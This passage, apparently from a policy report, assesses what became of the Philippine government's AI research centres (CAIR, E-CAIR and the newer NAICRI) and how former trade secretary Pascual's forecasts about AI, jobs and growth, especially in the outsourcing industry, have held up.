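DepEd and DTI had said that all seven would roll out that month, but it is hard to tell how many schools or offices were using them. The Daily Tribune (2026) reported that in January 2026 DepEd was still planning to pilot E-CAIR's tools that year. Angara saw a "marked improvement" in the department's data after almost a year of E-CAIR, but said there was "still a long way to go", according to The Post's *AI brings 'marked improvement' in education data* (2025). He gave no measurements with that remark.

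### How the promises held up

| Promise | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open on 9 September 2022 | Opened on 3 July 2024 | Missed by almost 22 months |
| Two government projects in the rest of 2024 | Work on school tools began before February 2025, but the exact dates are unclear | Possibly kept |
| Two company projects in the rest of 2024 | No client or contract has come to light | No record found |
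| First revenue in 2024 | No reported income, and at least some services were free | No record found |
| Become self-sustaining through research contracts | DepEd took over the centre and turned it towards schools | Dropped |
| Move to the Diliman campus | The centre went to DepEd instead | Dropped |

CAIR more likely than not had no paying client, since DTI had every reason to publicise the first one. The missing records on company projects and revenue don't prove that CAIR earned nothing, because a small contract with a private company might never make the news. The department's audited accounts for 2024 would be the best place to check.

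Pascual also left office too soon after the launch to deliver on his 2024 promises himself, and most of the work fell to Roque. The record therefore shows that his model didn't last through a change of secretary, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Philippine companies would have paid for the research.

Aldaba's three-year period for the centre to become self-financing runs until July 2027. But DepEd now funds and houses the centre, according to ECAIR's website *AI Research for Philippine Education*, and a centre that builds tools for its own department has few outside customers to charge.

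### The science department's new centre

The science department (DOST) launched a third centre, the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation (NAICRI), on 26 February 2026. It is based at DOST's Advanced Science and Technology Institute (ASTI) and is meant to be the main institution supporting NAIS-PH, the department's own AI strategy.

NAICRI's job is to coordinate national research, provide shared computing, and run AI tools that government agencies and other partners can reuse, according to DOST-ASTI's *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation* (2026). It starts with far more equipment than CAIR had. DOST-ASTI has run a national supercomputing facility since 2014, along with a high-speed network for universities and research institutions. Daily Guardian's *DOST launches NAICRI* (2026) also lists a service that gives agencies,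 researchers and small firms access to computing and ready-made AI models.

NAICRI is in some ways closer to the 2021 plan than CAIR was because it has shared computing, but a government department, rather than private companies, runs it.

DOST's launch material for NAICRI mentions neither CAIR nor E-CAIR, so NAICRI looks like a separate project rather than a successor that inherited their staff. DepEd has accepted NAICRI as the country's AI hub while continuing its own projects, according to SunStar's *DepEd promotes responsible AI integration in education*.

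DOST wants NAICRI to provide continuity "beyond political cycles", which CAIR lacked. But NAICRI's launch material includes no target for earning money from companies, and the supercomputing facility is free for students and researchers.

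## What did Pascual expect AI to do for jobs and growth, and what has happened?

Pascual expected AI to make Filipino workers more productive and lead companies to hire more of them. The outsourcing industry, where jobs seemed most at risk from AI, was still adding jobs in 2025, but more slowly than before. Nobody has shown that AI caused the growth. Some employers have cut staff because of AI, so Pascual's claim that "AI does not replace" was too strong. It is too early to judge the economic gains that officials cited around the launch of Roadmap 2.0, since the main estimates are for 2030.

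### What Pascual said about jobs

At the AI Asia Expo in early November 2023, Pascual told an audience from industry, government and universities that "AI does not replace; it empowers", according to DTI. On 15 November, he and President Marcos met technology companies and investors in San Francisco. Philippine News Agency's *DTI explores AI power to transform Philippine economy* (2023) reports him as saying that the country's AI policies and technologies would augment labour rather than replace it, leading to more hiring and new tasks. This paraphrase, based on a DTI release, is the closest Pascual came to a forecast about jobs, and it includes no numbers or dates.

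He sounded more cautious when speaking to the press at the launch of CAIR on 3 July 2024. Speaking partly in Filipino, he said AI would "definitely" have a disruptive effect and the country needed CAIR to work out how to respond, ABS-CBN reported. But he also said people would still have to figure out how to apply AI in fields such as farming and healthcare, and that "you need human experts to do that job".

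These statements are consistent if Pascual meant that AI would create more jobs than it removed, but not if "AI does not replace" meant that nobody would lose a job. He probably hadn't changed his mind between the two dates, because he had already told the Senate in October 2023 that CAIR would study AI's effect on jobs. The audiences probably explain much of the difference. In San Francisco he was trying to attract investors, while the reporters in Manila were writing for people whose jobs might be at risk.

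Pascual's forecast had two weak points from the start. The roadmap doesn't bind companies, so it can't make employers use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. And in 2024 Pascual had skilled jobs for experts in mind, but he didn't say how a call-centre agent might get one.

### The economic case for AI

The best-known number from the launch came from the planning secretary, Balisacan, who said the Philippines could gain ₱2.6 trillion a year, about 10% of its 2023 GDP, if businesses adopted AI. He didn't say who made the estimate, how they made it or when the gains would start. He also cited the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add US$2.6–4.4 trillion a year across various sectors, and said Pascual had mentioned it earlier. That estimate isn't specific to the Philippines.

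The source of the ₱2.6 trillion figure is still unclear. The closest published match is Access Partnership's *Economic Impact Report* (2024), which the consultancy produced with Google and released five weeks before the launch. It estimates the benefits to Philippine businesses at ₱2.8 trillion in 2030 if they adopt AI-powered products and solutions. The wording is similar and three of the sectors are the same, so Balisacan may have used a related study, but nothing confirms this.

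The ₱2.8 trillion covers companies' revenues and cost savings, according to the Inquirer's *Use of AI could ring up P2.8 trillion in revenues*. These gains aren't the same as economic growth. If better-targeted advertising helps one shop take customers from another, the first shop's revenue rises but the country may be no richer.

Two weeks before the launch, DTI Undersecretary Aldaba gave a different estimate, telling a forum in Cebu that AI could add 12% to GDP, or about US$92 billion, by 2030, according to Philstar's *DTI pushes for AI in businesses* (2024). Pascual's predecessor, Ramon Lopez, had cited almost the same estimate in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and NoypiGeeks attributed it to the consultancy Kearney. Google later commissioned a study from the research agency Public First, which put the potential gain at ₱1.8 trillion, according to InsiderPH's *AI adoption in PH could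 unlock ₱1.8 trillion in economic gains*.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US$92 billion (about ₱5.3 trillion) | Kearney, according to NoypiGeeks | 12% addition to GDP by 2030 |
| ₱2.6 trillion a year | Unknown; cited by Balisacan | Potential gain if businesses adopt AI |
| ₱2.8 trillion | Access Partnership, with Google | Revenues and cost savings of businesses in 2030 |
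| ₱1.8 trillion | Public First, for Google | Boost equal to 7% of the economy's 2024 gross value added |

The estimates measure different things, so Public First's lower number doesn't prove that the outlook got worse. But a range this wide is a good reason not to plan around any one of them. Some economists expect much less. Daron Acemoglu, for instance, argues that AI will raise overall productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper.

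The large gains also depend on companies actually using AI. Only about 15% of Philippine firms did, on figures published in December 2024.

### Why outsourcing is the hard case

The outsourcing industry (IT-BPM) is the hardest test of Pascual's forecast because many of its workers answer customers' questions, which chatbots can increasingly do. The industry had about 1.9 million workers and US$40 billion in export revenue in 2025, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. Contact centres and business process services employed 1.68 million of those workers.

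The industry's revenue equalled 7.4% of GDP in 2023, about as much as Filipinos abroad sent home, so heavy job losses would hurt many other businesses too. Most of the clients are foreign, and Cucio and Hennig cite an industry figure of 70% for North America's share of the market. Foreign clients can replace their Philippine call centres with software regardless of the Philippines' AI policy.

Pascual could still be right about hiring if AI makes Filipino workers so productive that clients send them more work. The economist JC Punongbayan examines this possibility in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), citing research in which AI helped customer support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour. Less experienced workers benefited most, which supports the idea that AI "empowers" workers. But a centre whose staff work 15% faster needs about 13% fewer hours to do the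 same work, so clients would have to send 15% more of it to keep everyone employed.

The industry has already been through milder versions of this. Laurent Junique, who runs the outsourcing company TDCX, told Fortune that password resets used to make up 10–15% of its calls for one airline. TDCX automated those long ago, and its agents moved on to harder problems (Lim (2025), in *Call center employees in the Philippines aren't worried about AI*). Two call-centre workers in the same article, from January 2025, said AI tools made them more efficient but were "not quite there yet". The tools have improved a lot since then.

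### Which jobs are at risk

Cucio and Hennig give the most detailed picture of which Filipino workers AI might help or replace. They matched the occupation of each of the roughly 80,000 employed people in the government's October 2022 Labor Force Survey to two existing scores.

- **Exposure** measures how far AI's abilities overlap with what an occupation requires. Its creators started with ten uses of AI, such as reading comprehension and speech recognition, and used survey ratings of how relevant each one is to different human abilities. They then weighted those abilities by their importance in each occupation.
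- **Complementarity** measures how likely AI is to help the worker instead of taking over. It depends on six features of a job, including how routine it is, how much responsibility it carries and how much it relies on communication. Lawyers score high and telemarketers score low.

An occupation counts as highly exposed or highly complementary if it scores above the median on that measure. By this definition, 36% of Filipino workers are highly exposed to AI. Of those, 61% are also in highly complementary jobs, such as teaching and management. The other 39%, or 14% of all workers, lack the protection of high complementarity. They include customer service representatives, accountants and secretaries.

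That 14% is probably more than six million people. Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry* cites a 2026 International Labour Organization (ILO) brief whose figures imply total employment of about 46 million, 14% of which is 6.4 million.

Outsourcing has a higher proportion of jobs at risk than any other part of the service sector, because 73% of its workers are contact-centre clerks. But the industry employs only about 3% of the workforce. Even if every one of its jobs were at risk, more than three-quarters of the workers whose jobs are exposed to AI but not highly complementary to it would work elsewhere, many of them in offices. Government workers are also highly exposed, partly because so many of them are clerks. A retraining policy aimed only at call centres would therefore miss most of the people who might need it.

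The scores rank occupations against one another. They aren't a forecast of job losses, and they can't be used to predict how many employers will buy the software or how quickly. Earlier warnings of this kind are a good reason for caution. Cucio and Hennig mention a 2017 ILO study that put 89% of the outsourcing workforce at high risk of automation, and the industry has grown since then.

The 14% may also be too low. The scores use American descriptions of each job, while some occupations in developing countries involve more routine work. And the exposure score dates from 2021, before companies had AI agents that could handle a customer's problem from start to finish.

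### Whether training is enough

The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), which represents outsourcing companies, thinks training is the main answer. Around the end of 2024, it called on the government to fund AI training and add AI skills to the school curriculum, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Amid AI onslaught, BPO group calls on PH gov't to upskill workforce*. IBPAP said 67% of the member companies it surveyed had already brought AI into their operations, and that early adoption could create opportunities. Under its own skills framework, IBPAP aims to upskill one million workers by 2028, more than half the industry's workforce.

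Pascual held a similar view. One of Roadmap 2.0's imperatives is retraining workers, and in San Francisco he said government and business were both responsible for preparing the workforce.

The BPO Industry Employees' Network (BIEN), a group of call-centre workers, doesn't oppose training but says it isn't enough. According to Context's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat*, BIEN's president, Mylene Cabalona, said that companies summarily dismissed workers when a client no longer wanted them, and that the industry had no unions to push for secure jobs and better pay. An agent who completed an AI course could still lose their job because a client left. BIEN supports a proposed Magna Carta for BPO Workers, which would set a standard entry-level wage and a living wage for the industry.

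By 2026 BIEN had more specific complaints about AI. Cabalona told Davao Today that companies had replaced quality assurance staff with software that grades calls automatically, and that hundreds of workers had been reassigned, suspended or let go. For workers who kept their jobs, companies cut the time limit on some tasks from 200 seconds to 170. BIEN wants the government to regulate AI at work, make sure workers know how it affects their jobs, and strengthen retraining.

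BIEN seems right that training can't fix insecure work. IBPAP's plan mostly helps people who still have an employer, or who can find a new one quickly. But stronger labour rights wouldn't bring back a foreign client that had switched to software, so workers would need both training and stronger rights.

### What happened to hiring and layoffs

Contact centres and business process services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, and companies were still opening offices in 2026. Concentrix announced a site in Quezon City that it expected to create 4,000 jobs, and Omega Healthcare talked about doubling its Philippine staff to 5,000, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026).

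This partly supports Pascual's forecast. But Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times that a company can cut some jobs while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without AI. The industry's employment growth has also slowed, from 8.2% in 2023 to 3.7% in 2025.

In July 2026 IBPAP cut its targets for 2028. It had been aiming for 2.5 million workers and US$59 billion in revenue. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) gives the two new scenarios:

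| | 2025 | 2028, slower growth | 2028, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1.89 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
| Revenue | US$40.3 billion | US$43.3 billion | US$50.5 billion |
| Revenue per worker | about US$21,300 | about US$23,400 | about US$23,600 |

The last row, calculated from the other two, shows revenue per worker rising by 10–11% in both scenarios, so the difference in jobs comes almost entirely from how much work the industry wins. It would need about 10% more revenue by 2028 just to keep the workers it has. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, described the change as a "shift from capacity to capability" (Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). This shift could mean that the industry grows without hiring people who are looking for their first job.

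AI is only one reason for the lower targets. Reaching 2.5 million workers by 2028 would have taken growth of about 9.6% a year, so the old target was probably out of reach anyway. US proposals to keep call centres at home could also discourage clients from expanding in the Philippines.

Surveys suggest that few companies have cut jobs because of AI so far. In a labour department study presented in April 2026 at a webinar hosted by the state think tank PIDS, 6% of surveyed firms reported AI-related job cuts. An IBPAP survey from late 2024 found that about 8% of outsourcing companies had reduced headcount, probably because of automation. The surveys cover different groups of companies, so they don't show that layoffs are becoming rarer. They also count companies instead of workers, so a large call centre that cut 1,000 jobs would count the same as a small firm that cut one.

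Some job losses may not show up as layoffs. Philippine law lets employers put workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Ammachchi reports allegations that the outsourcing company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers. Former employees blamed the loss of a contract with the telecoms company Verizon, so the case isn't clear evidence of AI replacing people, but it does show how little protection workers have when work disappears for any reason.

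Pascual's prediction that AI would create new tasks has proved more accurate. The labour department's study found growing demand for data analysts, AI engineers and prompt engineers, who write and test instructions for AI systems. But workers also said AI had added to their workload because they had to check its output for mistakes.

It is much less clear whether people who lose routine jobs can move into the new ones. Pascual wanted CAIR to study AI's effect on employment and to train workers, but it moved to the education department without publishing any known study of jobs. IBPAP has a target for the number of people to train, but there are no public results on trainees' later jobs or pay. Punongbayan argues that the government and IBPAP should first answer "upskill into what?", then judge training by whether people find work, keep it and earn more. Employers would also need to offer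 paid apprenticeships, because AI is taking over the simple tasks that new recruits used to learn from.
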